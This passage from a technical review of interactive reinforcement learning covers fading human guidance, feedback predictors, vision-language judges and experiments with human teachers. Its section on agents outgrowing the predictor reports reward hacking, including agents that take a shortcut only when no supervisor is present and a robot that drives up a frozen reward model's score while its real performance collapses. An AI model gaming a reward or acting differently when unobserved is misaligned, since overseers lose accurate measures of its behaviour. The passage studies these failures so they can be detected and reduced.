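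A 2025 method by Ma and colleagues also uses uncertainty, but it does not withdraw the guidance. It draws each state's bonus at random from a range of plausible success rates for that state. The range is wide after three successes in four attempts and much narrower after thirty in forty, so the bonuses become steadier as evidence accumulates. A designer who wants the agent to finish training on the task reward alone would still have to remove them.

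### DQN-TAMER

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, applied action biasing and a falling weight to deep networks, under conditions meant to resemble a real teacher. Their agent has one network for Q and another for Ĥ. It trains the Q network on the task reward with DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and the Ĥ network on feedback with Deep TAMER. It combines them only when it chooses an action, by taking the highest value of

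α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × Ĥ(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, and the agent multiplies α_h by 0.9999 after every step.

A program played the teacher and gave signals of +1 or −1. It responded to each step only with a certain probability, and its feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The agent's credit assignment treated these three delays as equally likely, so it was slightly wrong, as it would probably be with a human teacher. In some experiments, the feedback stopped for good after 30 episodes.

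The agents learned two tasks:

- **Maze:** the agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid with walls to reach a goal five squares away. It loses 0.01 per step and gains 1 at the goal. In one version it knows its coordinates, and in a harder version it sees only the eight surrounding squares.
- **Taxi:** the agent picks up a passenger on a five-by-five grid and drives to a destination. It loses 1 per step, gains 20 for a correct drop-off and loses 10 for a mistaken pickup or drop-off.

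The program approved of steps that reduced the distance to the current target, counted in rows and columns. This distance didn't account for walls, so the program could punish a step the agent needed to take to get around one.

Arakawa and colleagues compared DQN-TAMER with plain DQN, Deep TAMER, and a DQN agent that added the feedback to its reward. They averaged 30 runs, leaving out extreme results. In the maze, adding feedback to the reward helped when the feedback was immediate, but did no better than plain DQN when it was delayed. Less frequent feedback slowed every agent that used feedback, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly.

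When the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, DQN-TAMER beat the other three agents in both versions of the maze and in Taxi. Deep TAMER stopped improving, because it had no other signal to learn from. DQN-TAMER had explored efficiently under guidance and continued to improve from the task reward.

The experiments use both kinds of withdrawal, and their timing is only loosely connected. When the teacher leaves after 30 episodes, α_h is still 0.94 if those episodes averaged 20 steps, but only 0.05 if they all reached the 1,000-step limit. Depending on how badly the agent did at first, the predictor can therefore still dominate when the teacher leaves or have almost no influence.

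Equal starting weights also have different effects in the two tasks. Ignoring discounting, an unnecessary step away from the goal adds two steps, which lowers the return by 0.02 in the maze and by 2 in Taxi. Accurate predictions of approval (+1) and disapproval (−1) differ by 2. Guidance could therefore override an accurate Q in the maze until α_h fell to 0.01, about 46,000 steps into training, but in Taxi it would stop being able to do so almost immediately.

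These results are good evidence that action biasing with a falling weight can work despite late and irregular feedback and a teacher who leaves. Arakawa and colleagues did not compare this schedule with a constant weight or a different rate of decay, so the results are not evidence for choosing it over those alternatives.

In one demonstration, a small robot car learned to get through a physical maze from a person's facial expressions, captured by a camera. A classifier scored happiness as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. It got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the route.

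Random errors at this rate weaken the feedback but don't reverse it. A correct move would earn an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 instead of 1, and an incorrect one −0.7, so the predictor could still rank them correctly. Errors tied to a particular situation would be more serious. If someone frowned in concentration whenever the car approached a difficult corner, the classifier might give the correct turn negative feedback every time. The demonstration shows that learning was possible, but it had no comparison agent to show how much the expressions contributed.

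### Too early and too late

If the designer withdraws guidance too early, the agent's score drops soon after β does, and recovers when the designer restores the earlier weight. The drop comes from states where guidance had been overriding a poor estimate of Q. Restoring β is easy if the designer has kept the predictor, so briefly returning to the earlier weight is a reasonable way to test whether guidance was withdrawn too early.

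A slower schedule does not help an agent that began with the optimistic starting values described earlier, because the agent will stop following the advice whenever β gets low enough. The designer needs to change the starting values instead.

One sign that the designer has kept guidance too long is that the agent does better in test runs without it than in training runs with it. Another is that the score levels off near what the predictor achieves alone, while guidance keeps overriding actions that the agent has tried many times and found to be better. With Sarsa, the delay can go unnoticed for a while, because the algorithm estimates values under the guided behaviour and may underrate what the agent could do alone.

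### Withdrawn only in name

Sometimes β falls on schedule but the guidance keeps its influence. In control sharing, any β above 1 gives the predictor full control, so if β starts at 5 and falls by 2% per episode, the predictor keeps full control for the first 80 episodes. In action biasing, the guidance can keep its influence if the predictions grow as β shrinks, for example because the teacher starts pressing the key several times for each good move.

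Automatic rescaling can also cancel a schedule. Many programs divide rewards by their recent spread to keep learning stable, and Bahrpeyma warns that doing this to the combined reward can alter the balance between the task reward and the bonus. Suppose the task reward is still 0 on every step and the bonuses are +0.5 and −0.5 equally often. Dividing by their standard deviation turns them into +1 and −1. If the designer halves β, the bonuses become ±0.25, and the program turns them into ±1 again. Rescaling the two rewards separately prevents this only if the designer applies β after the bonus is rescaled.

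Reward shaping causes a further problem in deep learners that train on old rewards. DQN stores its moves in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. If the buffer stores the combined reward, each move keeps the bonus it had when the agent made it. Suppose the buffer holds the last 100 episodes, all of the same length, and the weight β falls by 2% per episode. The average weight in the buffer is then about 3.2 times the current one, as if the schedule were running 58 episodes late. Even after the designer sets β to zero, the learner keeps training on old bonuses until new moves have replaced all the old ones.

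The designer can avoid this by storing the task reward separately and adding the current bonus when the learner draws a sample. After β reaches zero, the samples contain only the task reward. The Q network may still hold inflated values from earlier training, but it no longer receives rewards that reinforce them. Action biasing never puts bonuses into the buffer.

### When a guarantee survives a falling weight

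With potential-based shaping, a designer might expect any schedule to be safe, because the bonuses cancel along every path. Bahrpeyma points out that multiplying them by a falling weight is not enough to keep this guarantee. If w is the weight when the agent leaves state s and w′ is the weight when it arrives in s′, the bonus has to be

γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s)

and not w × [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]. Suppose a cell has a score of 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the weight drops from 1 to 0.5 between the move into the cell and the move out. With plain multiplication, the move in adds 0.45 to the discounted total and the move out subtracts only 0.225. Passing through the cell now earns a net bonus of 0.225. With the correct formula, both amounts are 0.225 and they cancel.

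Changing the weight only between episodes keeps w and w′ equal throughout each episode, which avoids the problem if every final state has a score of zero. The error is also tiny if the weight is multiplied by 0.9999 at each step. With γ at 0.9, scores between 0 and 0.5, and a starting weight of 1, the total error is less than 0.0005, which matters only when two routes are almost equally good. An adaptive schedule that makes large changes in the middle of an episode is riskier.

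The replay buffer creates a second difficulty for these bonuses. Storing the scores from the time of each move preserves the cancellation along the original path, but a training sample then mixes moves from many stages of the schedule, so the network's target values keep shifting. Bahrpeyma suggests holding the scores fixed for a stretch of training, then emptying or reweighting the buffer before changing them. This wastes experience, and Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing the options.

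Such guarantees are hard to check. In a 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko, an AI model compares images, and the software uses the resulting preferences to learn a score for each state. The software periodically retrains the scores and recalculates the rewards in the buffer. Müller and Kudenko argue that the best policy stays the same, but Bahrpeyma could not confirm this from their description of the recalculation.

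Schedules based on performance have weaker theoretical support than fixed ones. Bahrpeyma reviewed methods that add an adjustable bonus to the task reward and found none that both responded to measured performance and had a proof that the bonus never changes the best policy. The theory does not rule out such a method, and the review does not cover the whole field.

A teacher's approval is not potential-based, so its influence has to disappear. The weight in Behboudian and colleagues' method reaches zero, while a weight repeatedly multiplied by 0.98 only approaches it. Under action biasing, βĤ only has to become smaller than the differences in Q, provided the agent keeps exploring.

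## Learning after the teacher has left

The designer can phase out guidance by gradually lowering its weight, but the person often leaves before then, as most of the Tetris trainers did. When the feedback ends, the designer can freeze the policy, let the agent keep learning from the task reward alone, or replace the person's feedback with signals from the feedback predictor.

Freezing works well when the agent already does the task well enough and the task won't change. If the agent on the grid takes ten moves to reach the goal when the teacher leaves, freezing it means it will always take ten, even though eight would be enough.

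Continuing to train on the task reward can close that gap, but only if the reward covers everything the designer cares about and the agent earns it often enough to learn from it. An agent that hasn't reached the goal before the teacher leaves has to go back to searching for it.

Relying on the predictor requires the most conditions to hold. First, there must be enough samples to train it accurately. Arumugam and colleagues write in their description of TAMER that the teacher's limited capacity to give feedback matters less once this is the case. The predictor must also stay accurate when the agent starts behaving in ways the teacher never saw. Finally, the teacher's judgement of an action must not depend on how well the agent has been doing. MacGlashan and colleagues note that TAMER relies on this assumption, and their experiment with virtual dogs provides evidence against it.

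### Ten minutes with a person, ten without

In *GUIDE*, Zhang and colleagues planned from the start for the teacher to leave. The trainer moves a mouse over a window while watching the agent, and the pointer's position gives a number between −1 and 1 at every step, so there are no gaps in the feedback to interpret. The software shifts all the feedback by two seconds in bowling and one second in the other tasks to allow for reaction time. The researchers chose these delays by trying the system themselves.

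The agent learns from a plain sum:

reward = task reward + feedback

While the person gives feedback, a second network learns to predict it, and the researchers hold back one run in five to check that the network isn't just memorising. After ten minutes the person stops, and its predictions replace the person's feedback for another ten. The method has no guidance weight to reduce.

This method combines reward shaping with a far-sighted agent (γ is 0.99), the same combination that taught virtual dogs to walk in circles. The tasks here make it safer. In the two maze tasks, each step carries a 1-point penalty and success earns 10 points. Feedback can at most cancel the penalty, so a loop never earns more than 0, while an approved route to the treasure earns 10. Bowling always lasts ten rolls, so the agent can't prolong it.

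The maze tasks are the treasure hunt and the chase from *CREW*. In the treasure hunt, the agent sees only the areas it has explored, and an episode lasts at most 15 seconds. The 50 participants knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks. The researchers compared their agents with the *CREW* version of Deep TAMER and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and SAC, that learned from the task reward alone. GUIDE uses DDPG, so the comparison with DDPG isolates the effect of the feedback. In the mazes, they also trained an agent on a hand-designed dense reward, which rewarded exploring and then getting closer to the target. They regarded it as an upper limit on what a person could achieve.

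GUIDE's lead over DDPG and Deep TAMER was clear only in the mazes. Its success rate there was up to 30% higher than DDPG's, and it reached the level of the reinforcement learning baselines in half the training time. These figures cover the whole run. Zhang and colleagues plot success through both phases but do not state separate gains for the ten minutes with a person and the ten without.

It is hard to say what the predictor contributed, because no agent in the study trained with a person for ten minutes and then continued on the task reward alone. The later improvement might have happened without the predictor. The evidence for the predictor itself is a set of examples in which it gave sensible scores to runs it had not seen.

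Before training, each participant took six short tests, including reaction time, predicting a ball's path and rotating shapes mentally. People with higher scores trained better agents, and the agents of the 15 highest scorers came closer to matching results from the hand-designed reward. The two tests with shapes were the best indicators overall, while faster reactions were associated with better results in the chase. The link was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but its strength is unknown because the paper reports a correlation coefficient of 7.522, and such coefficients cannot exceed 1. The correlation also doesn't show why these people did better. They may have judged the agent more accurately or paid attention for the full ten minutes. Either way, a predictor trained on one person's feedback preserves that person's weaknesses after the session.

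### Turning scores into comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* keeps GUIDE's first phase but changes how the predictor learns from it, because a trainer's scores drift. In the treasure maze, for example, a trainer might give wandering 0.8 and standing still 0.2 in the second minute, but by the ninth minute give wandering −0.2 and heading for the treasure 0.7. A predictor fitted to the raw scores would average the two scores for wandering to 0.3, barely more than standing still.

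Within each minute, though, the trainer was consistent. Wandering beat standing still, and heading for the treasure beat wandering. Pref-GUIDE recovers such rankings in three steps:

1. It takes ten consecutive clips with their scores, which cover about five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs.
2. In each pair it labels the clip with the higher score as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, it records a tie.
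3. It trains a predictor r so that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

To show that drift was a real problem, the researchers compared the scores that the same person gave to nearly identical clips at least 100 time steps apart. The scores often differed greatly, a pattern that was clear in the mazes and weaker in bowling. Rising standards could explain this inconsistency, but so could lapses of attention.

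Comparisons, however, determine only the differences between scores. If 5 were added to every score, the scores would fit the comparisons equally well, but the agent would get 5 extra points for every step it took without finding the treasure. A designer who uses such a predictor as a reward therefore has to choose the zero point deliberately.

The second half of the method pools the judgement of the 50 participants. Each participant has a separate predictor, and all 50 predictors vote on each pair of clips. The share of votes for clip A becomes the new label, so a pair with 35 votes for A and 15 for B gets a label of 0.7. A final predictor learns from these labels.

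The experiments reused the feedback and the half-trained agents from the GUIDE study. The agents then trained without a person for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in each maze, much longer than before. For the 15 trainers with the best test scores, individual comparisons beat GUIDE's raw scores in all three tasks. Across all 50 trainers, individual comparisons did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze. Voting did best for both groups. In both mazes it also beat the hand-designed dense reward, so that reward was apparently not an upper limit.

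Voting has an advantage in this comparison because each of its agents benefits from 50 people's feedback, more than eight hours per maze, while a GUIDE agent gets ten minutes from one person. A fairer comparison is with a single predictor trained on everyone's data. It outperformed voting in bowling but not in the mazes, which suggests that voting helps beyond providing extra data when the task is complicated. Removing either the short windows or the ties also made the individual version worse. As in the first study, no agent continued training on the task reward alone after the person left.

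### When the agent outgrows the predictor

A predictor learns from the states that a half-trained agent visits. As the agent improves, it visits other states, where nobody is there to judge what it does. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) gives the example of an agent that had to move up and to the right to reach a goal region. Reward models trained by the standard methods wrongly gave high ratings to continuing in that direction past the goal. The paper's remedy was to generate imaginary behaviour that the model rated highly and ask a person about it before the agent was deployed. Because this requires a person's answers, a designer should do it before the teacher leaves.

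Language models have the same problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) attributes part of it to a growing mismatch between the reward model and the policy as the policy changes, and proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's current internal states. This may help the reward model judge new behaviour, but it doesn't add new human feedback.

The predictor's standards also stay fixed. A person who was pleased in the tenth minute to see the agent find the treasure in twelve seconds might expect eight seconds by the fortieth minute, but the predictor still rewards the slower search as highly as before. Pref-GUIDE removes the effect of such drift from the training data, but its finished predictor is as fixed as GUIDE's. A fixed predictor cannot reproduce the way a teacher's praise can fade in COACH as the agent improves.

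The most serious risk is that the agent finds behaviour the predictor overrates and does more and more of it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising the expected return from it can never lower the expected return from the true reward. They proved that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. So practically every predictor is hackable in principle. The theorem does not establish how likely a particular agent is to find a policy that does damage.

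*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) provides some evidence on that question. In one experiment, the researchers trained a reward model during an early phase, then froze it and let the agent keep learning from its outputs. They ran this ten times in each of seven tasks, most of which let the agent collect reward without doing the job. In five tasks, the agents did as well on average as agents that received the true reward.

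The exceptions were severe. In a small grid where a shortcut is punished only while a supervisor is present, nine of the ten agents did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. In a tomato-watering game, the reward the agents collected rose while their real performance fell. A simulated four-legged robot was among the five apparent successes, but in one of its ten runs it exploited the frozen model so thoroughly that its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. That run hardly changed the average, so a designer who checks only average results could easily miss the failure.

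These reward models learned from a numerical reward. A predictor trained on ten minutes of one person's feedback would have less data and noisier labels, so it would probably be less safe than the five successes suggest.

### AI models in the teacher's place

An AI model that can judge images doesn't tire, so the designer can keep using it as the teacher indefinitely. Several recent experiments use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to supply the approval and disapproval.

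The closest to a teacher with two keys comes from Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*. Their model compares the current camera image with an earlier one and returns +1 if the robot is now closer to its goal and −1 if it is further away. They trained it on videos of successful tasks, treating later images as closer to the goal. On new simulated robot runs it got the direction right about 85% of the time, much like the facial-expression classifier in the robot car demonstration. They then used the signal as the only reward for improving a robot policy that had learned by imitation:

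| Reward used to improve the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| +1 or −1, general-purpose model | 53.3% |
| +1 or −1, specially trained model | 56.6% |
| Progress score from 0 to 1, specially trained model | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The signed feedback gained one percentage point, well within the variation between tests, and each row describes only one trained policy. Even the simulator's own reward gained only five points, so there was little room for improvement. Feedback from the general-purpose model may have made the policy slightly worse.

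The comparisons were also slow. Each took about seven seconds because the model wrote out its reasoning first, so the software requested one only every ten steps and reused the answer in between. Training took about 768,000 steps, so the comparisons would have taken about six days if made one at a time. When the software reused each answer for 16 steps, the success rate fell to 52.6%, probably because the answers were out of date by the time the agent used them. Wu and colleagues kept the model and the size of its signals fixed throughout.

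Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, had a vision-language model judge whether an agent had completed a task on a desktop computer. The judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, and answered 1 or 0. It made many mistakes. On Linux, it accepted about 25% of the failures and rejected about 52% of the successes. The researchers measured these rates on a separate set of tasks with known outcomes and corrected each judgement:

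corrected reward = (judgement − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

With the Linux rates, a judgement of "completed" becomes +3.3 and one of "not completed" becomes −1.1, so the correction turns a yes-or-no answer into signed feedback. Averaged over the judge's mistakes, a real success earns 1 and a real failure earns 0. With separate agents for each operating system, the success rates were:

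| Reward | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw judgements | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected judgements | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

These gains are substantial for such an unreliable judge, but it is less clear why the correction helps. It shifts and scales every judgement on one operating system by the same amounts, so episode length aside, it can't change which behaviour earns the most reward. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge this, and the benefit presumably comes from steadier learning. The correction also can't protect against a consistent mistake. A failure that the Linux judge always marks as a success earns 3.3 every time, more than three times the average for a real success.

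Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that the error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches new screens. If the judge came to accept 40% of failures while the correction was still based on 25%, failures would receive an average reward of about 0.64 instead of 0. They did not reduce the reward's influence over time. The agent had no other reward, so reducing that influence to zero would have left it with nothing to learn from.

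Other researchers also worry about false approval. According to *MARVL* (2026), irrelevant actions often earn small positive scores from a vision-language model, and agents collect these instead of making progress. *MARVL* measures the usual background level during the first 10,000 steps and pushes scores below a threshold towards zero. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reduces false positives by adjusting the model's written instructions until its judgements fit three to ten expert demonstrations. Sometimes the scores do not help at all, as in *GTR* (2025), where numerical rewards from a vision-language judge did not raise an agent's success rate in a card game.

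An AI teacher may also have little reason to express disapproval. Pressing minus is much easier for a person than working out a better action, but a language model query takes the same resources whether it returns disapproval or a correction. The teacher in *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) therefore approves good actions and corrects bad ones.

### An AI teacher whose influence shrinks

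The experiment that comes closest to annealing is by Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2025), in *LaGEA*. After each attempt by a simulated robot arm, a small vision-language model fills in a form describing what went wrong. The software converts the description into a signal for each step, positive when the robot moves towards the goal and in the direction the feedback suggests, and negative when it moves away. The weight on this signal is

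weight = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (1 − P)

where P measures progress and is at least the agent's recent success rate. If the minimum is 0.1, the maximum is 0.5 and P is 0.75, the weight is 0.2. It never reaches zero, but the signal applies only at steps where the task reward is −1, meaning that the robot has not succeeded.

The signal is based on changes in a score, like potential-based shaping, but the software compresses each change with a function (tanh) that shrinks large values more than small ones, so the bonuses no longer cancel. Leaving discounting aside, the robot earns 0.92 from two steps forward of 0.5 each and loses 0.76 from one step back of 1, so it gains 0.16 by going round in a circle. The damage is limited because the weight stays below 1, which keeps the total reward for an unsuccessful step below zero, while a successful step earns 1.

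On ten manipulation tasks with varying goals, the robot succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier method and 49.8% for an agent with the task reward alone. On four tasks from another benchmark, it succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the best earlier method. In six tests, the average success rate was 98.9% when the model used the form and 78.9% when it wrote freely, mostly because the robot almost always failed to press a button with free text. Chowdhury and colleagues say that the model still sometimes invents faults.

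### Should the stand-in fade as well?

GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE both keep the predictor at full weight after the person stops giving feedback. The best argument for doing so is Pref-GUIDE's result in the mazes, where agents trained for 50 minutes with a permanent predictor finished ahead of agents with a hand-designed reward. A predictor that steadily misled the agents is unlikely to have produced that result. But nobody trained the same agents while reducing the predictor's weight, which might have worked even better.

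One measurement from GUIDE suggests that at least part of the guidance becomes redundant. After two minutes of feedback, guided agents explored the treasure maze faster than agents without a teacher, but by the end of training both explored at about the same rate. If a predictor mainly helps an agent learn where to look, the agent no longer needs it after learning this, and any remaining influence adds only the risk that the agent will exploit the predictor.

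Evidence from systems that reduce guidance supports the same conclusion, though none of it comes from a direct test. The DQN-TAMER agent, whose guidance weight was falling, kept improving after its simulated teacher stopped giving feedback. When Chowdhury and colleagues removed the adaptive weight from their system, its performance dropped, but they did not test a weight that falls to zero. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) switches guidance off permanently once the average reward has risen steadily over several rounds of training. It argues that persistent guidance can do harm if the teacher is not very good, and wastes computation either way. Its teacher suggests movements instead of judging them, so its argument applies better to training with approval and disapproval than its results would.

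Another option is to keep the stand-in for the teacher but use it only to score states, as Müller and Kudenko do in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). Their guarantee is still unconfirmed, but if it holds, the bonuses based on these scores cancel out however wrong the model is.

If the designer trusts the task reward, the safer choice for now is to reduce the predictor's weight once the agent regularly earns that reward without help. If there is no such reward, the designer has to keep the predictor and should occasionally bring a person back to judge the agent's newest behaviour.

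The missing experiment would be easy to run. Pref-GUIDE's researchers already have copies of the agents that 50 people trained, saved when the feedback ended, including the network weights and stored experience. Starting from each copy, they could compare a frozen policy, the task reward alone, a permanent predictor and a fading one, without asking anyone to train another agent.

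## Testing with real teachers and recognising failures

Suppose an agent learns from both a teacher and a task reward, and after 200 episodes it takes the shortest route to the goal. Its final score doesn't show whether the teacher helped or the agent found the route through the task reward despite the teacher. To find out, the designer has to compare the agent with others and test them all without guidance.

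### A test plan

The comparison needs three agents with the same amount of practice: one that learns from the task reward alone, one from the feedback alone, and one from both. If the agent with both signals does no better than the one with only the task reward, the teacher's effort was wasted, and if it does no better than the one with only feedback, the task reward added nothing. A good standard to copy is Knox and Stone's from 2012, which requires the agent with both signals to beat the other two over the whole run and at the end. The designer should also tune the agent without a teacher as carefully as the others, because tuning it badly can make even unhelpful feedback look useful.

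Reward during training needs to be measured separately from final performance. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, used the optimality gap. They rescaled the task reward so that random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, then averaged the shortfall from 1 over the training run. If four evenly spaced tests give 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 1, the gap is 0.25. An agent that scores 0, 0, 0.4 and 1 reaches the same final score, but its gap is 0.65. That difference may not matter in a simulator, but a physical robot may have fallen over more often while learning.

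The designer should test saved copies of the agent that no longer learn, with the guidance weight β set to zero, as when deciding how fast to withdraw guidance. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) froze Tetris agents after every 80 placements and had each copy play 20 games. Testing should continue long after β reaches zero in training, to catch late collapses like the one in Mountain Car.

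The plan also needs several teachers. In one of the Tetris experiments by Knox and colleagues, 47 of 79 agents were clearing more than 100 lines per game by the ninth test, while 23 were clearing one line or none, so the average describes hardly any of them. A better summary, used in *Pref-GUIDE*, is the percentage of teachers whose agents had reached a given score by a given time. Ten training runs with one person's feedback predictor still count as one teacher, because they measure variation in the learner rather than between people.

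Finally, an evaluation should count the teacher's time. Suppose a guided agent needs 20 episodes to master a task and an unguided one needs 60, and an episode lasts 10 seconds at a speed a person can follow. On a physical robot, 200 seconds of teaching replace 600 seconds of unguided learning. In a simulator that runs a hundred times faster when nobody is watching, the unguided agent finishes in 6 seconds, and the teacher has wasted more than three minutes. The teacher's time also includes preparation. The instructions that Knox and Stone gave their Tetris trainers allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real session, so practice adds two-thirds to the session time.

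*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how to hold the teachers' time fixed. Ten experts spent 21 minutes with each of two tools for comparing robot behaviour. They made 86.7% more comparisons with the newer tool, and it led to better policies in seven of the ten sessions. If neither tool were better, a result of seven or more would still occur about 17% of the time, so the study gives much stronger evidence that the newer tool speeds up feedback than that it improves policies.

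### How people differ from an ideal teacher

Within minutes, real teachers start to depart from the ideal, which is to respond to every move, keep to one standard, and approve exactly as often as the agent deserves.

Human teachers give fewer signals as time passes. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues let people train a Tetris agent over the internet as often as they liked for seven days. Everyone who used the ordinary interface had stopped training by the time their agent had placed 2,800 pieces.

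Teachers also praise more than they blame. Knox and colleagues found this in every condition of both their experiments, and the earlier kitchen study found it too. Subtracting each teacher's average signal to correct for this would also remove some deserved praise, because the average should rise as the agent improves.

A teacher's rising standards are hard to distinguish from inconsistency, as the drifting scores in the Pref-GUIDE data showed. A designer can tell them apart by inserting the same recorded clip into a session several times. A steady decline in the clip's scores suggests a rising standard, while erratic scores suggest inconsistency.

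A teacher's disagreement with the task reward isn't always an error. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips from a fixed set of recordings, so their standards couldn't shift in response to an improving agent. They still often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar task reward. They may have been careless or valued something the reward left out, such as smooth movement. Agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. The participants also filled in a standard workload questionnaire, which takes little effort and belongs in any test of this kind.

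### Two experiments on Tetris teachers

In their first experiment, Knox and colleagues asked whether people teach differently when they know they are teaching. They told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback, and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. Both groups were actually training a TAMER agent. Some of the researchers expected the students who knew they were teaching to stop as soon as the agent looked competent, and others expected them to pay closer attention.

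The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. A study that is too small can miss a real difference, so the researchers also calculated how strongly the data supported "no difference" over a difference. The ratio was 4.28 to 1 for performance and 4.67 to 1 for the amount of feedback, which is moderate evidence that a designer gains nothing by deceiving teachers about their role.

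The second experiment tried to provoke people into giving more feedback by making the agent play worse when they went quiet. It had three groups:

- For 19 people, the agent always made the placement with the highest predicted feedback.
- For 30 people, the agent became more likely to choose a poor placement when its teacher's recent feedback became less frequent.
- For another 30 people, the agent misbehaved just as much, but in response to the feedback record of someone in the previous group. This separated the effect of bad play from the effect of bad play as a reaction.

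The agent's measure of recent feedback changed very fast. After a long run of feedback on every placement, it stood at 1. One placement without feedback cut it to 0.2, and a second cut it to 0.04. The agent then picked at random from five placements, ranging from the best to the worst by its own predictions, with the odds shifted towards the bad ones.

The plan failed on its main measure. Agents that always took their best placement learned to play significantly better than those in either misbehaving group (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024), and the amount of feedback did not differ significantly. Among 36 people whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, the reactive agents received more feedback than the well-behaved ones, but only at p < 0.1. Knox and colleagues present this as a technique for increasing feedback. That overstates the evidence, since they chose the 36 by their results, and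 even in this group the extra feedback did not lead to better play.

Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons why more feedback might not help. The bad placements may have led to positions where the agent learns to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needs to tell the best from the second best. Or the teachers may have become frustrated and judged less carefully. To find out which, they propose keeping the same positions, replacing every human signal with one from a fixed rule, and training the agent again. If the agent still does badly, the positions are the cause.

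The instructions also differed slightly between the two experiments. In the first, people were told to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. People in the second were told to press a key if they felt it was necessary, and they gave the same agent less feedback. The amount of feedback is therefore a poor basis for comparing teachers across studies with different instructions.

### Showing teachers a graph

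Li and colleagues tried to keep teachers interested by adding a bar chart above the Tetris board. For 16 people it showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and for 19 it showed how uncertain the agent was about each placement. Another 16 saw no chart. The agent counted as uncertain when the current position was unlike the three most similar positions that had already received feedback, so any key press shortened the bar, even if the judgement was wrong.

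| What the teacher saw | Extra time spent training | Extra feedback | Final lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chart | – | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 220% | 165% | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 128% | 390% | 645.1 |

Both charts made people train for longer and press more keys. The differences in play are large but not statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24), so the data don't fully support the paper's summary that performance rose with one chart and fell with the other. The results do fit the maxim the researchers quote, "you get what you measure", because people who saw uncertainty worked to reduce it.

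In a longer article, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), Li, Whiteson and colleagues tested that explanation by simulating distraction. They took the recorded feedback of the people who had seen no chart and, for each placement that had received no feedback, added a random plus or minus with a certain probability. They then trained new agents on the altered records. At a probability of 25%, these agents performed about as poorly as those trained by people who had watched the uncertainty chart, and were about as uncertain on average.

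This makes distraction plausible but doesn't prove it, because Li and colleagues tried several probabilities and picked the one that fitted. After the first 400 placements, that probability matched the uncertainty less well than 50% did, perhaps because people became more distracted once the agent stopped improving. Still, it is sensible to design the training so that teachers aren't pressed for a verdict when they have none.

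A much larger test suggests that such displays have a smaller benefit. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), the Amsterdam museum study, showed every visitor their agent's performance and showed some of them how their relatives' and friends' agents ranked as well. The ranking increased the number of steps on which visitors gave feedback, but the effect size was only 0.10 on a scale that runs to 1. The effect size for the agents' final scores was 0.04, with p = 0.30. With 561 teachers, the study should have detected a substantial benefit.

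### Gains that came from programs

The engagement gains just described came from human teachers. Two other proposals have much stronger learning curves, but those curves come almost entirely from simulated teachers.

Karalus and Lindner let the teacher add a counterfactual explanation to a minus. The teacher can say that another action would have been good in this state, or that this action would have been good in another state. TAMER then trains on two examples instead of one, and an extra term in the loss pushes the network to represent the two differently. In three simulated tasks, explanations about actions made the agent learn faster than ordinary TAMER, even when the teacher responded less often or gave lower-quality feedback. Explanations about states helped less and lost their advantage when the feedback was poor. Adding correct but unrelated examples also helped less, which suggests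 that the benefit did not come merely from more data.

All the feedback came from a program that had already learned to solve each task, so it always had a better action to suggest. A person may recognise a bad move without knowing a good one. Karalus and Lindner did not measure the extra mental effort, and they say definite results will need human trainers.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, had teachers score whole episodes from 0 to 10. The software turns each pair of scores into a label, the probability that the episode with the higher score really was better:

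label = 1 − ½ × 1/(difference + 2)²

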